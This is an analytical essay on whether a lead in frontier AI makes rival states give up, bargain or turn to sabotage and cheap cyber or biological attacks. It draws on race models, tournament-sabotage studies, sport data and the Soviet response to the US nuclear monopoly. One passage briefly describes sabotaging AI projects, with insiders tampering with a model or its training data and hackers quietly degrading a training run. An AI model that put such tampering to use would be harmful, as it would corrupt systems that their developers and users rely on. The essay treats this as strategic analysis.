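# Whether a Lead in Frontier AI Deters Rivals or Pushes Them Toward Cheap Disruptive Attacks

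## Two predictions about rivals who fall behind

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. The leader is the company or state with the best systems at a given time. A laggard is a rival whose systems are less capable, and the lead is the gap between the two. Analysts usually measure the lead by how many months the laggard would need to match the leader's current systems.

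Many people in American AI want the lead in frontier AI to be as wide as possible, and part of their argument depends on a guess about how rivals who fall behind will behave. One prediction is that a large lead makes competing look hopeless, so rivals stop or negotiate an agreement. The opposite prediction is that a large lead frightens rivals and leaves them no conventional way to respond, so they turn to cheap ways of doing harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or a biological weapon.

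These predictions concern different acts. A lead could deter a laggard from competing by convincing it that building rival AI isn't worth the money. The same lead might have no effect on whether the laggard attacks, because deterring an attack means convincing the laggard that the attack would fail or bring punishment.

### Why rivals might give up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the hopeful prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports it. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would grow isolated, until even they would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive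 all the benefits".

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year American lead would leave room for safety work but a two-month lead would not. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. He expects them to negotiate because "they'll know they won't win". The economics newsletter Noahpinion made a milder claim in 2026, that China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead.

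Some arguments for a lead don't depend on rivals giving up when they fall behind. In its scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic wants democracies to be ahead so that they can shape the rules for AI.

The weakness in the bargaining half of the prediction is that the laggard has to trust the leader to keep its promises after the leader no longer needs to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) divides this into two problems. First, a promise holds only if breaking it would do the leader more harm than good, and a state with overwhelming AI might gain so much that ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, would hardly matter. Second, governments and the aims of the people in them change, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence about later conduct. The offer is therefore hardest to believe when Aschenbrenner would make it. Patell and Guest do think that restraint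 is easier to demonstrate when the rival is unsure what the leader can do or wants to do, because the rival then needs less reassurance to hold back.

### Why rivals might attack

The second prediction stems from the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer stop the leader from getting its way, militarily or otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*, is more extreme and requires advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Such an advantage would be very hard to gain over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the leader's AI would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can achieve this, since even a few surviving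 warheads could do unacceptable harm.

A lead may also be too small to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels, where an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. People who expect short leads to matter usually assume that AI progress will speed up further progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible turning point after which the leader can hold or widen its advantage indefinitely. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a fast enough "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

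The second prediction depends on what laggards believe. Eric Drexler's AI Prospects essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that a side that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, could respond in extreme ways, possibly including nuclear ones. Aschenbrenner would offer his deal when the outcome becomes clear, but Drexler thinks growing confidence about who will win is itself the danger and uncertainty helps to keep the peace. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point. He wants the deal in part to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, and he expects strong incentives to strike first while there is still time. Both could be right if the danger is highest while the lead is growing and rivals resign themselves to it afterwards.

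Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. They also give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's programme. Patell and Guest note that specialists disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is.

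Fear of a decisive advantage is a fairly good reason to expect sabotage of the leader's AI project but a much weaker reason to expect cheap attacks on other targets, a gap that proponents of this argument rarely address. A government terrified of the leader's AI wants the project to stop, and shutting down a hospital's computers doesn't stop it, except as blackmail. Aschenbrenner does worry about cheap biological weapons, and about North Korea using them to hold other countries hostage, but in his account the danger comes from a rogue state getting hold of superintelligence and has little to do with being behind.

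### Six things a laggard can do

| Response | What the laggard does | Is it still trying to match the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Cuts its effort or stops because it no longer expects to catch up (discouragement) | No |
| Keep competing | Goes on developing its own systems | Yes |
| Copy | Closes the gap through theft, espionage or distillation | Yes |
| Sabotage | Damages the leader's AI project itself, by cyber or physical means | Often, since slowing the leader also narrows the gap |
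| Misuse | Mounts a low-cost cyber or biological attack to harm or coerce | Not by this means |
| Bargain | Accepts limits in return for safety, benefits or influence | Depends on the deal |

Copying the leader's model counts as competing, and it matters to both predictions because it gives a rival that has fallen behind less reason to despair. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to reproduce part of its ability. Another is to steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies generally reached level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

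Whether an attack counts as sabotage or misuse depends on its target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes insiders who tamper with a model or its training data, and hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. Such sabotage is the basis of the paper's proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The paper also acknowledges that states in dire circumstances may threaten assets unrelated to AI. A cheap cyber or biological attack on such assets would be misuse, even if the attacker's grievance was about AI.

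An attacker doesn't need its own frontier model. It can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, or no AI at all.

A state that has fallen behind can also choose several of the six options at once. An attack is a substitute if the state attacks instead of competing, and a complement if it does both. The strong form of the second prediction is about substitutes.

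### A worked comparison

A small sum shows why the two kinds of deterrence come apart. All the numbers in it are inventions. Continuing to compete is worth

*pV − c*

where *p* is the laggard's chance of catching up, *V* the value of parity with the leader, and *c* the cost of the effort. Let *V* be 100 and *c* be 20, and let quitting be worth zero. With *p* at 0.5, continuing is worth 50 − 20 = +30. If the leader pulls away and *p* drops to 0.1, continuing is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the laggard should quit. The break-even point is 0.2. This is the first prediction in its simplest form, and formal race models elaborate on it.

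The laggard decides based on its own estimate of *p*, which can be badly wrong. Noahpinion notes that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in January 2026 but released a preview only in April, so in the meantime outsiders comparing released models were judging the frontier by older ones.

The earlier result depends on valuing quitting at zero. If the laggard expects the leader to dominate it, staying behind is itself a loss. If that loss is 200, continuing beats quitting by 0.1 × (100 + 200) − 20 = +10, so the laggard stays in at the same poor odds that made it quit before. A lead therefore discourages a laggard only if the laggard thinks both that it can't catch up and that it can live with losing. Amodei's carrot and Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference are meant to persuade it that it can live with losing, so the credibility problem is serious for both.

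Misuse has a different formula:

*qB − k − sR*

Here *q* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *B* the gain if it does, and *k* its cost. The last term is the expected punishment, where *s* is the chance of attribution (establishing who carried out the attack) and *R* is the damage that retaliation would do. If *q* = 0.5, *B* = 30, *k* = 1, *R* = 40 and *s* = 0.4, misuse is worth 15 − 1 − 16 = −2 and the laggard refrains. Lowering *s* to 0.2 raises that value to 15 − 1 − 8 = +6, and the laggard attacks.

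The second formula does not include *p*, the chance of catching up, so with attribution at 0.2, an attack is worth +6 to a laggard whether its odds of catching up are even or close to zero. Both laggards attack, but only the one with even odds keeps competing. Someone who noticed the attacks only after the other had quit might wrongly conclude that the lead had caused them.

A lead can still change misuse, but it has to work through something other than *p*.

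Falling behind could raise the stakes for a rival. With attribution at 0.4, raising *B* from 30 to 40 changes the payoff of misuse from −2 to +3. Fear would encourage misuse in this way, but only if an attack helps the laggard against the leader.

It could also change the odds, in which case a lead may well reduce misuse. Noahpinion imagines a China with a big AI lead emptying American bank accounts, while the United States can't hack back because China's better AI also defends against attacks. The leader is the attacker in that example, but a laggard that attacked would run into the leader's superior defences. With attribution at 0.2, cutting *q* from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers misuse from +6 to zero. AI that helped investigators trace attacks would also reduce misuse, by raising *s*.

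The second prediction is probably most defensible when it rests on punishment, because a laggard with good prospects has more to lose, and this version doesn't assume panic. Suppose that a laggard would lose access to chips and customers if misuse were attributed to it, and with them the +30 that competing was worth. *R* is then 70 instead of 40, and at an attribution chance of 0.2 misuse is worth 15 − 1 − 14 = 0. Once the lead has destroyed those prospects, the laggard can no longer lose them through punishment, so *R* falls back to 40 and misuse is worth +6. At an attribution chance of 0.4, misuse has a negative value in both cases, so this effect matters only where attribution is already poor.

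Finally, a lead might push the laggard from competing to attacking if it can't afford both. A state with a budget of exactly 20 can pay to compete or to attack, but not both. It competes when *p* is 0.5, since +30 beats +6, and attacks when *p* is 0.1, so the attack does replace competing. This is hard to believe when the attack costs 1, because a state that can find 20 can generally find 21. The cheaper the attack, the weaker this argument gets, unless the scarce resource is something like skilled hackers.

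### Did the lead cause it?

Misuse by a rival that has fallen behind does not by itself show that the lead caused it, because the same attack might have been just as worthwhile without a gap. Three checks help to distinguish these possibilities.

The first thing to check is whether the behaviour began, or clearly grew, after the gap opened. A state that was already robbing banks online ten years before then did not start because it fell behind in AI. Growth after the gap opened is weaker evidence than it looks, because better hacking tools make attacks easier for everyone. If states with no stake in the AI race also stepped up their attacks over the same period, better tools are the likelier explanation.

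Another question is whether the attacks replaced competition or accompanied it. A laggard that attacks while still buying chips and training models could be responding to the lead, but it hasn't given up hope of catching up.

Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. Internal documents would be the best evidence but seldom become available, and public statements are easy to make and often false. The choice of target can be more informative. Stealing cryptocurrency suggests the attacker needs money, and damaging a training cluster suggests it fears what the leader is building there.

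## What race models and contest experiments predict

In the payoff comparison, the laggard's chance of catching up was fixed. In a real race, that chance depends on how hard the leader works, and the leader works harder if it expects the laggard to keep competing. Economists studied this problem in patent races long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Why a small head start can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a patent race stays competitive and when only one firm keeps competing. In their simplest model, two firms pay a steady cost for research, and the first to make a discovery wins the patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment grows with its experience, defined as the time it has spent on the project. Neither firm can speed up, so whichever started first always has more experience.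 One firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, they would expect losses.

The firm behind quits even though it could still get lucky and win. If both firms carried on, the early starter would be the first to gain enough experience that continuing pays even against a rival, and nothing would drive it out after that. The firm behind would then be losing money and would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the firm behind leaves at the start to save the expense, however short the head start was. A nearly even chance of winning isn't enough to keep it in the race if it has no hope of becoming the favourite.

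The possibility of leapfrogging restores that hope. If research has two stages and the second requires a preliminary invention, the less experienced firm may by luck make that invention first, which puts it ahead and may force the other firm out. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, the firm behind can speed up its research and catch up before the leader reacts.

In an invented example of the version with a delay, the patent is worth 100, and in each period a firm can stand still, take one step at a cost of 5, or sprint two steps at a cost of 20. The leader needs one more step and its rival needs two. If the leader takes a single step, the rival can sprint, tie, and win the patent half the time, for an expected gain of 50 − 20 = 30. If the leader sprints too, the patent goes to the leader because it has more experience, and the rival loses its 20. In the only stable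 outcome, both firms choose at random. The leader sprints 60% of the time and otherwise takes one step, while the rival sprints 30% of the time and otherwise quits. If the rival is one step further back, it can't finish in time, so it quits and the leader takes the single step. Raising the value of the patent wouldn't bring the rival back.

Firms that are nearly level therefore compete hard, and a clear gap ends the contest. This is the most rigorous support for the prediction that a lead makes rivals give up, but it depends on two assumptions that fit AI badly. The first is that the firms can't both make money by staying in. If they could, neither would quit, and an AI company can sell plenty of services from second place. The second is that quitting carries no penalty, which is wrong for a laggard that finds losing unacceptable.

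A laggard that can draw level by copying the leader has a reason to stay in the race even when there is only one prize. If copying always leaves it a step behind, it should quit a race with one winner, though it could still do well in a market where second place is also profitable.

### How a lead affects safety

Most models of AI races assume that everyone keeps competing and predict how much safety the competitors will give up. In a few, including the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), competitors can slow down.

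*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets up the basic race model. Several teams, each with a fixed capability, choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. To each team, building a working AI is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

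When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is

*Δ / e*

up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the next team. To see why, call the leader's safety level *s*. The laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, so winning is worth about *s − Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard leaves the leader alone if *s − Δ* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *s* can be no higher than *Δ/e*. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.5 lets it be completely safe.

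In this model, a wide lead lowers the risk of disaster and additional teams raise it. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five. But the laggard chooses only how careless to be, and can neither leave the race nor attack. Armstrong and colleagues also cap enmity at 1, so that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They mention that some teams might hate each other that much, but leave that case outside their scope. This omission limits the model's relevance here, because people who predict desperate attacks have roughly that kind of laggard in mind.

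In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins and add a measure of "decisiveness", or how much a small edge in performance improves the odds of winning. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's odds, so both states stay careful. When small edges are decisive, states cut safety drastically if they discover they are close and compete less if they discover they are far apart.

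Their example of a close race is Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The case fits the model, but public humiliation might have caused the same rush even if no one in Washington had estimated the gap.

How long the race lasts also affects safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who imitate whichever strategy earns more. They can follow safety rules, ignore them to go faster, or copy their opponent's last move. If ignoring the rules makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, safe play takes over only when the risk of disaster from unsafe play is above 78%, although everyone would be better off playing safe once that risk passes 33%. The developers all start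 level, so the simulation has no true laggard.

### The capable but frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft posted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a less reassuring conclusion about gaps. In its model, two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology, and in every period each may move up a level by chance. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version brings a better chance of strategic victory but a greater risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe and always works. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is again the enmity between the two states and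 is always less than 1.

A laggard at the bottom level has only a crude version to deploy. Its decision to deploy depends mainly on enmity multiplied by how well that version performs. If either is low, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up, because both states then start deploying. If both are high, the laggard deploys immediately at full risk. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands.

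The result is that the race is most dangerous when the laggard is too far behind to win carefully but close enough to win by gambling. Evenly matched rivals can be somewhat patient, and a laggard with no hope of winning gains nothing from recklessness. Stafford and colleagues would rather reduce the enmity between the rivals, but they point out that other countries could, in principle, also make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader get out of reach.

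This model comes closer than the others to predicting attacks, because deploying the technology can mean using it as a weapon. In one of the draft's examples, a state builds a new cyberweapon and uses it against a rival's financial institutions. But that state is still trying to win the race with the technology the race is about, rather than giving up and turning to a cheaper form of attack.

In the model, knowledge also grows without any spending, so the laggard never has to decide whether competing is worth the money. Stafford and colleagues expect that if competing became ruinously expensive, most states would put their resources into other technologies or other sources of strategic advantage. The strong form of the attack prediction depends on a claim like this about substitutes, but this one is their judgement, and their model doesn't test it.

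### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, give the leader a reason to stop. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Four things determine the payoffs:

- the capability gap, *Δ*
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing
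- the cost of losing control of the AI, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, where a high value makes the stronger state less sure of winning

A state that races gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes no such risk and can still win, so "pausing" in this model is closer to careful development than to a halt. A state's expected payoff is

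*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* its rival's, each equal to 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race.

The following payoffs come from setting *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 1 in the paper's formulas. Each pair lists the leader's payoff first. With no gap, the two states are equal and the labels "leader" and "laggard" are arbitrary.

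| Choices | No gap | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.06 / 0.57 | 0.79 / 0.13 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.69 / −0.14 |
| Both race | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.66 / −0.11 |

With no gap, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and end up with 0.28 each, although each would have had 0.50 if both had paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.

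With a gap of 0.3, the leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does. It will probably win anyway, so racing would mostly add a risk of catastrophe. The laggard does better by racing, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 18%. This world is called Subversion, and with these numbers it replaces the mutual race at a gap of about 0.22.

Making loss of control more harmful changes both outcomes. At a gap of 0.3, the laggard also pauses once *C* is about 4, which produces Safe Harmony. With no gap, a *C* between roughly 1.6 and 8.9 produces Trust, where each state will pause or race depending on which it expects the other to do.

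The name Subversion is misleading, because the laggard just keeps developing AI while the leader is being careful and doesn't subvert anything in the leader's project. The laggard persists because the model assumes that racing costs no money. At a gap of 1, its chance of beating a paused leader is about 1 in 5,000, yet at *C* = 1 it still races because the alternative gives it an even smaller chance. Any realistic bill for chips and electricity would make it stop. The model therefore can't show discouragement, and its results aren't evidence that laggards never give up.

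Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that fear of catastrophe would restrain either side once a race is under way, because the loser suffers the catastrophe as much as the winner does. In simplified form, suppose that deploying first is worth *L*, deploying second is worth *F*, and either way there is a chance *h* of a disaster that does harm *D*. Each side then chooses between *L − hD* and *F − hD*. The *hD* terms cancel, so only the difference between *L* and *F* affects the choice, however large *D* becomes.

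The algebra is right, but it assumes that the laggard faces the same *h* whether or not it waits. If its restraint makes a disaster less likely, or persuades the leader to slow down, *D* no longer cancels. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and a large enough shared danger makes restraint stable. The model that better fits a laggard depends on whether it thinks the leader can still be stopped or slowed.

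### What these models can't decide

| Model | What each side chooses | Can the laggard save money by leaving? | Can it damage the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Research effort | Yes | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level | No | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety level | No | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | Whether to deploy, and how powerful a version | No, since waiting and learning are free | Only by deploying the technology itself |
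| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | No, since racing is free | No |

Of the five models, only the patent model lets a discouraged laggard save money by leaving the race, and none includes a cheap cyber or biological attack. Because no model contains both options, they can't show whether a lead makes rivals give up or attack. When a laggard in one of these models cuts corners on safety, we learn something about accidents but very little about aggression.

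Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that attacks, or the threat of them, can keep a leader from rushing ahead and so make a big advantage harder to get, which is also the idea behind MAIM. But the only options in their payoff table are racing and not racing. Adding sabotage to the Subversion case would make pausing riskier for the leader, because its valuable, half-finished system would be exposed to attack for longer.

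### Contests in which players can hurt each other

Models that include sabotage come from the economics of the workplace. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Edward Lazear (1989) modeled workers who compete for a promotion and can raise their own output or lower a colleague's. The worker with the highest output wins, so lowering a rival's output by one unit helps as much as raising one's own by the same amount. A bigger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's therefore increases both effort and sabotage, and Lazear concluded that firms may do better to make pay more equal.

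In Lazear's model, sabotage and effort go together as complements, but a contestant who falls far behind may turn to sabotage alone. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a unit of progress or damage raises the chance of winning by 4 percentage points in a level contest but only 1 point in a lopsided one. The expected gain from either then falls from 4 to 1. If a unit of progress costs 2 and a unit of damage costs 0.5, a contestant who is level will do both, and one who is far behind will only do damage.

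This is the best case I can construct from tournament theory for the claim that laggards turn to sabotage, and it is limited. The laggard has less reason to sabotage than before, but its reason to work has fallen even more, so sabotage makes up a larger share of its remaining effort.

With more than two contestants, saboteurs must also choose whom to attack. In *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003), Kong-Pin Chen showed that the most capable worker tends to attract the most sabotage, because that worker is the largest obstacle to everyone else's promotion. By that logic, the leader in AI should expect to be the main target, even for laggards who are also competing with each other.

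Laboratory experiments support the link between stakes and sabotage. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch had some participants act as employers who set the prizes and others as workers who chose how much to produce and how much of their colleagues' output to destroy. Effort and destruction both rose as the gap between prizes widened. Destruction fell when the instructions called it "sabotage". In an earlier experiment with Matthias Kräkel and Reinhard Selten, published in 2007, they observed the effect of attribution on a small scale. Participants sabotaged less when others could see who had done it, although those who were harmed tended to retaliate.

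Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm used real work in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010). Participants prepared letters and addressed envelopes for half an hour at a dollar apiece, and in the tournament the top performer also won a 25-dollar bonus. Without peer reviews, the tournament made people work harder. In other sessions, pay depended on how participants' peers counted and graded their output. There, participants in the tournament marked each other down and worked less hard, apparently because they expected the same from others.

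The race models leave out this drop in effort. A contestant who expects sabotage may stop trying without being behind. A state might likewise cut back an AI programme because it expects someone to wreck it, and an observer would easily mistake this for discouragement. These pay experiments show that high stakes produce sabotage, but neither had an established leader whom everyone could see, so they are weak evidence about whether being behind also produces it.

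### Footballers and golfers

In professional sport, contestants' relative strength is public and they play for large sums of money. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, in *Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (2005), studied Spanish football after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. They compared league matches with cup matches, where the same teams played under unchanged incentives. Teams attacked more in the league, but they also obstructed their opponents more, and the number of goals didn't rise. A team that had gone ahead became more defensive and allowed its opponent fewer attempts. So the leading team had its own reasons to obstruct the trailing one.

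In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, Christian Deutscher, Bernd Frick, Oliver Gürtler and Joachim Prinz (2013) studied differences in ability in the German Bundesliga. Weaker teams relied more on fouls, which targeted the stronger side, while favourites relied more on productive play. This fits the idea that a laggard does whatever it is still relatively good at. But the finding is an association, and a team that spends the match defending will commit more fouls whatever its intentions.

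Golf is a cleaner test of discouragement because one player can hardly interfere with another's shots. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, then far better than everyone else. When Woods was playing, the more skilled players scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. Brown's explanation was that full effort isn't worthwhile against an overwhelming favourite. She found no sign that the other golfers switched to riskier play, which is slight evidence against the idea that a dominant leader makes rivals gamble.

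Even if the effect is real, it is tiny, since 0.8 strokes is about 0.3% of the roughly 280 a professional takes over four rounds. It may also not exist. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined the evidence in a 2014 paper and found no reliable sign that Woods made his opponents play worse. They blamed Brown's result on problems with her statistical design. Woods chose which tournaments to enter and favoured difficult courses, so a fair comparison needs careful adjustment for the course and the field. The Woods effect is therefore weak evidence that a big lead demoralises rivals.

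### From contestants to states

The lesson that seems most likely to carry over is that sabotage responds to incentives. People sabotage more when the gap between prizes is larger and less when others can identify them. This does not depend on the saboteur being an employee or a footballer, and a government that thinks AI will decide its future faces a larger prize gap than any worker.

Findings about discouragement in golf apply less well to governments. A golfer who gives up loses some prize money and enters another tournament next week. A government may not get another chance, and it has more ways to keep competing, such as copying the leader or spending more. But a state could also save a great deal of money by abandoning frontier AI, whereas a golfer has already paid for the trip and gains little by playing badly. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, and an effect of a fraction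 of a stroke, even if real, doesn't help decide.

The experiments also have referees, fixed prizes and an end. Retaliation in them means losing some output or receiving a yellow card. Between nuclear powers it could mean war, which should make states more cautious than the students who addressed envelopes in an experiment. But governments also employ people whose full-time job is to attack foreign networks, so another attack takes little extra effort.

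The largest mismatch between tournaments and AI rivalry is the purpose of sabotage. Sabotage helps a tournament contestant because it lowers a rival's score, so the evidence applies to attacks on the leader's AI project and hardly at all to misuse. Under tournament theory, a state too far behind to benefit from slowing the leader has no motive to attack.

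## How rivals answered the nuclear lead

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American nuclear monopoly in those four years is the closest precedent for the AI lead that Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope for, and the Soviet government thought its survival was at stake.

### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet atomic project began during the Second World War, before the American nuclear monopoly, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). When the United States bombed Hiroshima, the physicist Igor Kurchatov had been running the project since 1943 with few people and very little uranium, even though Soviet spies were sending home reports on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. According to a popular history, Gateway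 to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*, Soviet leaders had long known about the American work but hadn't understood the scale of the weapon. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, a special committee under Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, took over the project.

The Soviet bomb effort existed before the American lead became visible, and it grew enormously straight afterwards. The motive is fairly clear. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin and the leadership saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, even though the two countries were allies at the time. According to the American record in The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, opened a meeting with Stalin on 8 August by saying how gratified he was that they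 were fighting on the same side again. The evidence on Stalin's private reasoning is thinner. *The Project*, Conquest's review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), quotes Holloway calling his own analysis "inevitably incomplete and provisional".

Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 not to look for cheap methods. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bomb project employed more than 300,000 people, most of them mining uranium, in a country that had just lost about 27 million people in the war. In the earlier payoff comparison, *c* was huge and *p* was uncertain, but Stalin valued life under an American monopoly so little that quitting was never attractive.

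Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but Beria wanted the one that was known to work. Holloway estimates that spying saved a year or two, and that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. The bottleneck was uranium, which spying couldn't provide. Soviet engineers also built a plane to carry the bomb by copying American B-29s that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East.

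As far as anyone knows, the Soviet spies at Los Alamos never tried to sabotage the project. Moscow had more to gain from stealing the bomb's design than from delaying the Americans.

The Soviet Union also relied on its army to counter the American nuclear lead. According to figures Khrushchev later published, the armed forces shrank from more than 11 million people in 1945 to under 3 million in 1948 before growing again. Even the smaller army could threaten Western Europe, which gave Stalin a way to retaliate against an atomic attack before he had atomic bombs. He also spent heavily on jet fighters, radar and air defence.

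Soviet leaders publicly played down the atomic bomb. Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Holloway argues that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about starting a war and less willing to compromise, because concessions would have looked like fear. Both tendencies appeared in Berlin, where Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors in June 1948, but his forces didn't shoot down the aircraft that supplied them.

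The Berlin blockade is the closest example from these years of a rival that was behind using coercion that required few resources. But it is weak evidence that the American nuclear monopoly led to such coercion, because the immediate dispute was over a new currency and Western plans for a West German state, and would have existed without the bomb.

### The deal that Moscow refused

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous atomic work, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was running. A few days later the Soviet Union proposed destroying the bombs first and working out the controls afterwards, and the talks ended without an agreement.

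This was an example of the credibility problem that Patell and Guest describe. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. But better terms might not have helped. Holloway doubts that Stalin would have accepted any arrangement that kept him from building a bomb. If that's right, the lagging side wanted parity more than reassurance.

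### What Washington expected

American estimates of how long the monopoly would last varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, talked of up to 20 years, while Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw it from Washington, had said three or four. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), traces Groves's confidence to his belief that the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore and that the Soviet Union had little of its own. But Soviet miners found plenty, much of it in eastern Germany.

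In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 to be the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. It repeated the estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test, by which time an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. When Truman announced the discovery, Moscow falsely claimed that it had possessed the weapon since 1947. The United States had overestimated its lead and the Soviet Union lied about the size of the gap, even though the question was simply whether a bomb existed.

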